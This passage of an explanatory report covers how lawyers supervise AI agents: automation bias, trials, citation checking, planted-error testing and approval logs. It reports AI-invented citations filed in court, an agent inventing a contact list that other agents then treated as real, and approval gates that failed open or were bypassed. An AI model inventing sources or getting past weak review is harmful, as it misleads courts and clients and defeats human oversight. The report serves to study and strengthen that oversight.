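The researchers then built an assistant that checks a case against seven legal requirements, recommends an answer on each, and links to the supporting passages in the creditor's papers. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

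Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for students without it, and took a quarter less time. But most of the paperwork was sound, so a student could score well without finding many defects. The share of defects students caught matters more to a supervising lawyer than their overall accuracy.

| What the defect should have led to | Reviews of a case with the defect | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
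|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| A corrected claim | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The largest improvement was in catching creditors who asked for too much, which is the mistake in the flour debt. The evidence for this is weak, because several students could review the same case, and Worledge and colleagues warn that the difference depends on one or two cases.

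The evidence that the assistant reduced false alarms is stronger. When students rejected a case because the evidence didn't support the balance, they were right 30% of the time without the assistant and 57% of the time with it.

This trial tested whether people catch errors, including the assistant's own. Students overrode most of its wrong recommendations, but accepted a few where unaided students had reached the right answer. But they were new to the work and used the assistant for only one session, so the trial can't show whether they would have trusted it more after six months. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

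Another difference is that the students used AI to check a creditor's paperwork, whereas Marsh has to check paperwork that an AI system prepared. The firm could copy the Los Angeles arrangement by giving her a second system that compares each claim form with the file and links to what it finds.

### Trials of speed and quality

Three other randomised trials with law students measured how fast or how well they worked, but not how many errors they caught.

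At the University of Minnesota, about 100 students wrote memos on an unfamiliar subject, legal restrictions attached to personal property. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to combine five sources into a statement of the rule, and the other group worked unaided. The group with AI finished faster and did 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. Both groups then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, and the group that had used AI earlier still did better. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that early use of AI would weaken students' understanding, as Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains.

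In the final task, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their memo with Gemini. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. This result is the most relevant to supervision because some students evidently accepted changes they should have rejected, but the researchers planted no errors, so the share of bad changes the students caught is unknown. The researchers' advice to avoid using AI when tired or very short of time is sensible for reviewers too.

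Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, asked 206 students at nine American law schools to answer questions about three legal complaints. Some students saw passages that AI had highlighted, some a one-sentence AI summary, some both and some neither. Highlighting alone cut the average time by 30%, from about 22 minutes to 16, and accuracy stayed at around 86%. The summary alone made no difference.

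These students had no bad summaries to catch. Two lawyers had rated 100 of the tool's summaries beforehand, and the researchers chose only from the 58 that both considered fit to publish. That was a reasonable way to study speed, but a supervising lawyer also has to deal with summaries like the other 42.

The remaining trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), gave students Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources that it looks up; o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers; or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and raised productivity in five of six tasks, by between 50% and 130%. The scores don't show whether a student who handed in a better letter had corrected the tool's mistakes or the tool had made none.

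### Invented cases in court

Court records contain many errors that nobody caught before filing. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 1,600 examples from 35 countries in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Legal Futures reported that the total had reached 2,149 by October, and that a separate British tracker listed 81 confirmed or suspected cases. Williams gives a later figure of more than 2,293.

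Langham (2026) breaks down the American entries by year:

| Year | American cases |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 37 |
| 2025 | 524 |
| 2026, to late July | 668 |

The number of cases may have stopped growing. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that it fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully or using better tools, but courts may also be writing about the problem less often now that it is familiar.

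All of these totals are too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many invented citations go unnoticed, that judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. The totals also include people without lawyers, who account for 60% of the American cases.

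A larger database wouldn't show how often lawyers catch false citations, because nobody counts the ones they remove before filing. Catching an error also doesn't guarantee that the filing will be correct. In one Louisiana case, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. The clerk had reviewed the draft properly, but the corrected version was new AI output and needed its own review.

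### Real citations that support the wrong conclusion

Looking up every cited case in a database would catch only some of the errors in court filings. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 such errors by the company LawDistrict. Of these, 53% were cases that don't exist, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher, because they are harder to spot and the analysis includes only errors that someone found.

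Suppose the agent tells the café company that interest runs from the date of the invoice, and cites a real judgment with the correct case name, court and page. But the contract in that case expressly said that interest ran from the invoice date, and the flour supplier's contract doesn't. Marsh would have to read both the judgment and the supplier's contract to see the problem.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because a draft that never mentions the £2,000 payment contains nothing false for Marsh to look up. Williams argues that reviewing a document can't reveal what is missing from it, even in principle, and that the only remedy is to redo the work. That is a little too strong for a small debt file, where a solicitor who knows that debtors often claim to have paid will look for a payment anyway. But Williams's argument is still a reason for Marsh to read the debtor's emails and the bank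 records before the agent's draft.

### How well software checks citations

Software can do some of this checking, but it also makes mistakes. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI agents with access to legal databases could find citation errors in excerpts, largely from American appeal briefs written before 2022. Half of the excerpts contained citations altered for the test, for example by inventing a case, giving a real case the wrong name or changing what a court had decided.

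An agent using GPT-5 found the most errors, at 84.4%, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors but raised far fewer false alarms.

| For every 100 errors | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 84 | 63 |
| Correct passages flagged by mistake | About 122 | About 20 |

The GPT-5 agent therefore finds about 21 more errors but raises roughly 100 more false alarms, or nearly five for each extra error. If a solicitor needs two minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each extra error takes about ten minutes to find. That time is well spent on a court filing but not on a routine letter. In practice each extra error would take longer to find, because real briefs contain fewer errors than the test did, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

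Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the databases. When a correct citation was missing from CourtListener, a free collection of American judgments, the GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged it a quarter of the time. A firm with a paid database should get fewer of these false alarms. Missing page numbers also caused errors, and the agent found only 52.8% of wrong page references.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited page supported the sentence that cited it. The models were given the text of the page, so the results did not depend on access to a database. Fourteen versions of leading models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time when Verma substituted an unrelated case. Detection fell to 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs when the citation pointed to a different page of the same case.

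The models tended to accept a page because it discussed the right subject. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only about 4% of good citations in court opinions, but it missed 63% of the wrong pages. When Verma told the models to check the page itself, they found more errors but also wrongly flagged more good citations.

A wrong page number is a useful test, even though the error is usually harmless. A model that accepts the wrong page because it is on the right subject may also accept a judgment that doesn't support the argument. A hurried solicitor can make the same mistake, so a software check and a human check may miss the same errors.

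### Automation bias in novices and experts

The best experiments on why people miss a machine's mistakes come from aviation, medicine and psychology. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that warned them of problems. When the computer failed to warn of a problem that the gauges plainly showed, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds of responses followed the recommendation, even though the gauges contradicted it.

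Experienced people catch more of an automated system's mistakes than novices do, but they still miss many. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. This should worry a firm whose most junior solicitor reviews its claim forms.

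*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that instructions to be careful don't prevent it. It also described *complacency*, in which people stop checking a machine closely enough. This happens mainly when other work competes for their attention, as it usually does for solicitors.

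In one of the experiments behind that conclusion, people managed two flying tasks while a computer monitored the engines (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*). They noticed about a third of the computer's failures when it was consistently reliable, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People can evidently monitor a machine well when they have reason to doubt it, but they have little reason to doubt a dependable agent.

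### Long sessions and rare errors

Attention also declines with time. Mackworth (1948) studied this decline in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* because wartime radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their performance fell noticeably within the first half hour. The testers in Anthropic's experiment similarly refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and their task was much closer to approving an agent's work.

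People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in crowded images, a task similar to baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up looking sooner.

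If the debt firm's agent makes an error in 2% of its filings and substantive letters, about two of the 100 documents that the firm's two solicitors review each week will contain one. Reading a claim form is different from scanning a picture, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with legal documents. But a solicitor who has approved 49 good documents in a row has a similar reason to look less carefully at the next one.

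Better tools may therefore make each remaining error harder to catch. Williams repeats a 2024 Stanford study's estimate that commercial legal research tools give incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls that study outdated. If the rate has since fallen to 2%, lawyers are much better off overall, but they get less practice at spotting errors.

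### Losing the skill to check

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, argues that designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, and the skill they need to take over fades because the machine now does the everyday work. The failures they must handle are also likely to be the hardest cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

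Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising agents gradually weakens a person's ability to supervise. Their position paper relies partly on users' own accounts. They mention experienced programmers who assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it has passed its tests.

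*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so a heavier workload or a change in patients might explain some of the fall.

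The Minnesota students, by contrast, reasoned better after using AI. The two results are compatible because the students used it for one task and then had to write the next memo themselves, while the doctors had worked with it for months. Marsh might learn a lot from an agent's summary of an unfamiliar rule, but become worse at drafting particulars of claim if she never drafts any. A trainee who joins the firm now may never learn to draft them.

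### How often users approve an agent's requests

The best recent figures on everyday approvals come from programmers. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, and often set it to ask less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

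In an earlier study of Anthropic's users, new users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

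The rules and bypasses are more informative than the 97% figure because they show people avoiding the decision altogether. A busy solicitor might do the same by approving a whole batch of letters at once, or by asking the software to stop showing a certain type. The debt firm should prevent individual reviewers from changing these settings, and treat any request to change them as a sign that the reviewer has too many letters to check.

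### Is human review worthless?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes a strong case against relying on human oversight. After examining 41 policies, Green argued that people mostly can't supervise algorithms as these policies require. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because they make flawed systems seem safe to use and let institutions blame the human supervisor for failures. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its staff can supervise it.

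Williams examined the rules and guidance for lawyers, litigants and judges in New York and found that they, too, repeatedly require careful review without any evidence of how well it works. A managing partner who writes "a solicitor will check all output" in the firm's policy is also requiring review without that evidence.

Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, seems to support an even more pessimistic view. The testers would have added almost nothing to the company's automated check, which missed only six of the 143 dangerous commands they refused. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

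Catch rates differ too much between groups for that result, or any other single figure, to describe all human review. The testers were doing other work when a request interrupted them, and had nothing personal at stake. In Los Angeles, unaided students had a definite question to answer and the documents in front of them, and they caught 61% of the inflated claims. The court's own attorneys had four minutes and no standard checklist, and they approved all six of the seriously defective requests in the sample.

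Even an unreliable reviewer can be worth paying for. On the firm's earlier figures, a review costs £24 and the agent has a 2% chance of making a £5,000 error, so the review pays for itself if the solicitor catches more than 24% of errors. The students' catch rate of 61% would easily justify the cost, but the testers' 13.6% would not. The firm therefore needs to find out whether its own solicitors catch more than 24%.

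### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, which is discouraging because approving a claim is a decision.

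The Los Angeles trial is a partial exception. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, but students who used it were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of them. That difference may be due to chance. On the remaining requirement, whether the creditor had asked for more than its original claim, the assistant alone was more accurate than the students who used it.

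These results suggest dividing the work between Marsh and software according to which does each task better. Software should recalculate the interest and compare the sum on the claim form with the sum in the letter. Marsh is likely to be better at deciding whether the café company's bank confirmation looks genuine, whether the client would rather keep a customer than win £4,400, and what to do about a debtor with cancer. She can ask the client about things that are not on the file, which the students in these experiments could not do.

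### Measures that help reviewers

Good experimental evidence supports forming a view before seeing the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before making their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of reducing this tendency on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, though they still accepted some. Participants most disliked the designs that were most effective.

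In matter 212, the software could show Marsh the invoice, the contract and the bank records, and require her to enter the sum owed before it reveals the agent's figure of £6,400. If she enters £4,400, the software highlights the difference. This check takes several minutes, so the firm should use it for claim forms and letters before action, and expect some complaints.

Reviewers also do better with *evidence they can check quickly*. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of an AI system's answers made people more likely to accept wrong ones, while evidence they could verify reduced the problem. Their own assistant helped most where students would otherwise have had to search many pages. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62%, and the students checked it 30% faster. The trial didn't include an assistant without links, so it can't show how much of the improvement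 came from the links.

The links could also give false reassurance. Mitchell and colleagues report that some users take the mere presence of a citation as a sign that the answer is right. A link in the handoff record should open the bank's confirmation at the line showing the £2,000, and the firm should record whether Marsh opened it.

*Specific questions* probably help too, although the evidence is weaker. The Los Angeles students answered a list of questions about each case and rejected more defective claims than the court had, but they also had more time, which may explain the difference. Specific questions are still easy to try. Unlike "Approve claim form?", the question "Has the debtor paid anything since the letter before action?" directs a solicitor to the bank records.

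Reviewers become more careful after seeing the system fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced some wrong diagnoses during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could be wrong. Some still didn't check everything. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions are not enough. The firm could have new reviewers work through a dozen old matters that the agent got wrong, including one where the mistake was an omission.

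Research on attention suggests that review sessions should be shorter, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Nobody appears to have tested how long a lawyer can review an agent's work before getting worse at it. Until someone does, two half-hour sessions a day seem safer than one five-hour session on a Friday, and the firm should put claim forms at the start of each session.

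Solicitors need to do some of the work themselves to keep their skills. Marsh could prepare one claim a fortnight from the original documents before looking at the agent's version, then compare the two. The comparison would also reveal any payment, email or contract term that the agent had left out, which she could easily miss if she read only its draft. No trial shows how much practice would be enough to maintain these skills.

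## Testing and recording supervision

The debt-recovery firm's plans assume that 2% of its standard letters contain an error, that its solicitors catch 70% of the errors in the work they review, and that about 18% of requests fail when only one solicitor receives them. These figures are guesses, but the firm can replace them with measurements from its own files with a few hours' work a month.

### What a clean sample shows

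Each week a solicitor reads ten of the 200 standard letters, chosen at random. Suppose all 60 letters read in the first six weeks are correct. Under the *rule of three*, which *A Look at the Rule of Three* explains, if n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 60 letters the limit is 5%. To get it down to 1%, the firm would need 300 letters without an error, which would take 30 weeks.

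The rule estimates the highest error rate that could plausibly produce a sample with no errors. If 5% of the letters were wrong, each letter in the sample would have a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that all 60 were right would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A higher error rate would make an error-free sample even less likely.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. The firm could make the same mistake. Even if 2% of its letters are wrong, it has about a 30% chance of finding no errors in six weeks. If it finds one error in 60 letters, the upper limit rises to nearly 8%, by the formula in Cook's *First time seeing a rare event*.

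The calculation also assumes that the agent works the same way throughout. A supplier may well replace the model within 30 weeks, and a bad template edit in week 20 would make the first 19 weeks of results irrelevant. The firm should restart the count after any such change. The firm could also read 60 letters in the first week, which would take three hours, and run the agent more slowly that week to make time.

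The conclusion from a clean sample also depends on how many errors the reader notices. If the solicitor notices only 70% of errors, the upper limit on the true error rate after 60 apparently clean letters is about 7%, not the 5% that would apply if the solicitor noticed every error.

### Sampling work that nobody flagged

The sample of the agent's work that a firm reviews has to include work that nobody flagged, or the firm will not find the matters the agent should have escalated. The SRA expects the same when a solicitor supervises people.

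American litigators have long dealt with this problem. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents. Software often sets the order in which people read them, and many are never read. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes the *elusion test*, in which lawyers read a random sample of the rejected documents. The share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, one side sampled 2,397 of 590,706 rejected documents and found two relevant ones, according to FindLaw. That rate is below one in a thousand, but it suggests that about 490 relevant documents were missed among all those rejected.

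An elusion test can still mislead if it covers only documents that nobody read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with five million documents.

| | Reviewers judged relevant | Reviewers judged irrelevant | Nobody read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
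| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who sampled only the unread documents would assume that the reviewers had made no mistakes and conclude that the review had found 76% of the relevant documents. Sampling all three groups lowers the figure to 37%, because the reviewers had wrongly rejected 300,000 documents. The gap can be large in practice too. ACEDS reports a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which a test of the unread documents put the share of relevant documents found at 100%, while an expert's check of a sample from the whole collection put it at 64%.

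The sample sizes in the example come from a 2018 court order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018). It required the parties to mix the three samples and give them to a lawyer who didn't know which group each document came from or what anyone had decided about it. A result of 70% to 80% was consistent with a good review, but the parties also had to consider how important the missed documents were.

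The debt firm has three similar groups of debtors' emails:

- emails that the agent treated as routine
- emails that it escalated and a solicitor told it to ignore
- emails that it escalated and a solicitor acted on

If Helen Marsh approved the café company's proof of payment without checking it properly, the mistake is in the second group, and a sample of the agent's routine work would miss it. Each month the firm could mix 20 emails from each group and give them to a solicitor who had not worked on those matters. With only two solicitors, it may have to pay someone from outside the firm for a day. The firm should also look at what was missed, as the court did, because one expired limitation period matters more than ten misspelt names.

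### Planting known errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that a firm places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. If the firm plants 40 and its solicitors catch 28, the catch rate is 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. If it plants only 10 and they catch seven, the catch rate is still 70%, but the range is about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to be much use.

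Even a 55% catch rate is well above the 24% at which a £24 review pays for itself on a possible £5,000 error. But the overall rate can hide a low rate for one type of error. If the solicitors caught all 20 wrong sums but only eight of 20 omissions, their catch rate for omissions would be 40%, with a range of about 22% to 61%. Because the low end of that range is below 24%, the firm couldn't be sure that reviewing for omissions was worth the cost.

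Omissions deserve a separate count because they are easy to miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. The reviewers were AI systems, so the figures don't apply to solicitors, but a firm that tests its solicitors by planting only wrong numbers will probably overestimate how many errors they catch. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The debt firm can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes its agent has made.

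Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests a way to test whether planted errors resemble the agent's own. The firm divides the share of the agent's errors that reviewers miss by the share of planted errors that they miss. If solicitors miss 60% of the agent's errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is two, and the test with planted errors overstates how well they catch the agent's. To find the agent's errors, someone with plenty of time has to redo a sample of approved matters from the original documents. Ghanem proposes the ratio mainly for software and reports no trial of it with people.

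Planting more errors produces a useful result sooner but makes the test less realistic, because people are more likely to catch an error when errors are common. Planting four a week among the 100 filings and substantive letters would produce 40 results in ten weeks. But if the agent makes two errors of its own in those documents each week, they would contain six errors a week instead of two.

Seeded errors in the review queue test only the solicitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI companies supervising their own research agents, proposes spreading seeded errors across everything the agents do and counting those that get past both the software and the people. The debt firm could send its agent an email with proof of payment on an invented matter. If the agent stops for 90% of such emails and solicitors handle 70% of those correctly, the firm catches 63% overall.

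### Keeping planted errors away from clients

A solicitor might miss a planted error, and the firm might then file it. The court would receive a claim form deliberately inflated by £2,000, possibly with a signed statement of truth, and the firm would struggle to explain that it had inserted the false figure itself.

The safest test uses an invented client and debtor, or a copy of a closed matter with the names changed, so that the false figure never enters a real client's file, where the agent might reuse it. The software that submits documents should block anything on a list of test matters, which neither the agent nor the reviewers should be able to see. The test matter's email addresses should also all belong to the firm. Someone who does no reviewing, such as the office manager, keeps the answers, tells the solicitor the result straight after the decision, and checks that every planted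 item has been removed.

Marsh may recognise an invented matter because she has never heard of the client, though with 600 matters she probably won't notice every time. When she would notice, the firm should accept a less realistic test rather than alter a live file. It should tell solicitors that tests take place without saying when, and use the results to change the workload before using them to judge anyone.

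The firm must test the block before relying on it. Jarmak built an approval queue for an AI agent and later found that some scripts went ahead without approval when a required component was missing. Jarmak advises making each part of a gate fail on purpose, in a test environment where the agent can't take real actions. The debt firm could reject a test claim form, edit another after approval and switch off the approval program. If any of these forms still reaches the submission stage, the block doesn't work, and both planted and real claims could be submitted without valid approval.

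### A drill for the notification chain

A notification drill uses the same invented matters to test whether requests reach someone in time. The firm should send the test requests when notifications are most likely to fail, such as ten minutes before closing on a Friday, while Marsh is on leave, when both solicitors are in court, or the morning after a software update. It could also divert one request away from Marsh's mailbox to see whether the timer passes it to Tom Reid.

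If 17 of 20 test requests are acknowledged before their deadlines, the success rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. The three failures are more useful than the percentage because they can show the firm what to fix. For example, if one request went to a former employee, the firm can correct the recipient that afternoon. The firm must also check whether the 17 acknowledged requests led to decisions.

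*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also divides the total delay into the time from the agent's action to the software's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. For a debtor's email, the firm would time how long the agent takes to ask the solicitor, how long the solicitor takes to decide, and how long the agent takes to apply the answer. If the whole process took two days, reminding Marsh would help only if most of that time was spent waiting for her.

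The firm should let some test requests go unanswered through every stage to see what the agent does. It can test the email stages every month but the telephone stage less often, since staff who receive too many practice calls may stop hurrying to answer real ones.

### Reading the usual measures

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for the Australian government that groups systems by who governs the agents. In the simplest group, one organisation governs them all. In the next, several organisations share agreed rules, and in the last, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. If the café company uses its own agent to answer letters, the debt firm no longer governs every agent involved and falls outside the simplest group. Tests of the firm's own agent then won't show how the two agents behave together.

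The framework recommends that an organisation that governs all its agents limit how much each person reviews. If the work exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. It should also track how long items have been waiting, approvals per hour, the time spent on each item, and the rates of escalation, override and seeded-error detection. Reid and colleagues drew on existing research and conversations with practitioners, and did not test how well these controls work.

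An override is a decision to reject or change what the agent proposed. Most of these measures, apart from the seeded-error rate, can change for good or bad reasons.

| Change | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests wait longer in the queue | Several clients are slow to answer questions | The solicitors have too much work or aren't seeing requests | Whether anyone has acknowledged the oldest items |
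| Solicitors spend less time on each item | The handoff records have improved | They have stopped opening the attachments | Which documents they open, and the seeded-error catch rate |
| The override rate falls | The firm fixed a common fault | The solicitors have begun to trust the agent too much | The error rate in a blind sample of approved work |
| The escalation rate falls | The firm exempted replies such as "noted, thanks" | A new model now decides disputes by itself | A sample of emails that the agent treated as routine |

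Time spent on review is especially easy to misread. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. If the firm redesigns its handoff record and reviews become quicker, it still needs seeded errors to find out whether they are more accurate. A few long reviews can also raise the average enough to hide dozens that took ten seconds, and a long recorded time may only mean that Marsh left a file open while she had lunch.

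### Does a 99% approval rate prove rubber-stamping?

A 99% approval rate looks bad, but a careful reviewer of a very good agent would produce one. Suppose that solicitors never reject a correct document. All of these combinations then lead to 99% approval:

| Documents with an error | Errors that the solicitor catches | Documents approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 99% |
| 2% | Half | 99% |
| 10% | One in ten | 99% |

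The firm therefore can't draw conclusions from the approval rate until it knows how often the agent is wrong. Once it does, the rate can be strong evidence against a reviewer. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, and the rule of three can be used to work out how many approvals are needed to justify that conclusion. If Marsh approves 500 documents in a row without a change, her true override rate is probably below 0.6%, so if 2% of the documents contain errors, she is probably catching less than about 30% of them. Fifty documents would be too few to conclude this, because even a perfect reviewer might not have met an error yet.

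The firm should also count unchanged approvals separately from corrected ones, and include rejected and timed-out requests in the total. Jarmak points out that if a reviewer approved every database query only after correcting it, an agent that was always wrong would have a 100% approval rate.

At Pressler, the New Jersey debt-collection firm, the lawyer's workload is better evidence of rubber-stamping than his 98.5% approval rate. He typically reviewed 300 to 400 claims a day and sometimes as many as 1,000, according to McNulty. On the day he approved the claim against Daniel Bock, working eight hours without a break would have given him about 43 seconds per claim. Nobody at the firm had looked at Bock's contract with the bank or the agreement that transferred the debt.

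### What to record

*CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2015) reported that the two federal agencies used Pressler's computer log, which showed a four-second review, to argue that the lawyer could not have formed a professional judgement. Such records can be used against a firm, but a firm without them can't show that a careful review took place. The SRA also expects firms to record why they chose their arrangements.

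A useful record lets an outsider see who decided what, and on which information. For the escalation in matter 212, it might look like this:

| What to record | Matter 212 |
|---|---|
| The question and the options | Claim £4,400, claim £6,400 or wait for the client |
| The agent's set-up | The model version, instructions and letter template in use on 12 May |
| What the solicitor had and what she opened | A locked copy of the handoff record; she opened the invoice, the ledger and the bank's confirmation, but not the contract |
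| Who decided | Helen Marsh, from her own account |
| Help from other software | A second system compared the sums and reported a £2,000 difference |
| Decision and reason | Claim £4,400, because the client confirmed on 13 May that it had received £2,000 |
| Times | Requested at 10.05 a.m. on 12 May, acknowledged at 11.40 a.m., decided at 3.20 p.m. on 13 May |
| What happened next | The agent corrected the balance on 13 May, and the firm filed the claim on 20 May |
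| Later problems | None so far |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that AI companies record what kind of review each output received, how much AI helped with it, what defects were found, when, and how serious they were. The date matters to a law firm because a regulator or insurer may ask when the firm first knew about a problem. The record also needs to include requests that nobody answered, because a record of decisions alone will omit the worst failures.

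Each agent needs its own identity in the log, linked to a named person. Reid and colleagues warn that shared accounts make it impossible to trace an action to whoever was responsible. They also describe a public experiment in 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and others took this as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it. A law firm's matter record should therefore show who or what made each entry and which document it came from, so that nobody mistakes an agent's guess for a fact the client supplied.

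The firm should keep these records for at least as long as a client could sue it, which in England is usually six years and occasionally up to 15. It should limit access to them because they contain confidential information. The firm should also keep test results with them, including poor ones. If it measures a catch rate of 40% and does nothing, that result becomes evidence against it, but the same result would help its defence if the records show that the firm then reduced the workload and the catch rate improved.

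### Is a log of approvals proof of oversight?

Many lawyers doubt that clicking "approve" amounts to real supervision. SpotDraft's *What Meaningful AI Requires as Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that Annabelle Thomas, a legal director at Heineken, told a 2026 panel that it is often just theatre. SpotDraft, which sells contract software, adds that an approval button records only that somebody clicked "yes".

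That is correct, and a more detailed log would only partly solve the problem. It could show that Marsh opened the bank's confirmation, but not that she read it. A written reason is better evidence, but she could write "figures checked" without checking the figures, and software could write something more convincing for her.

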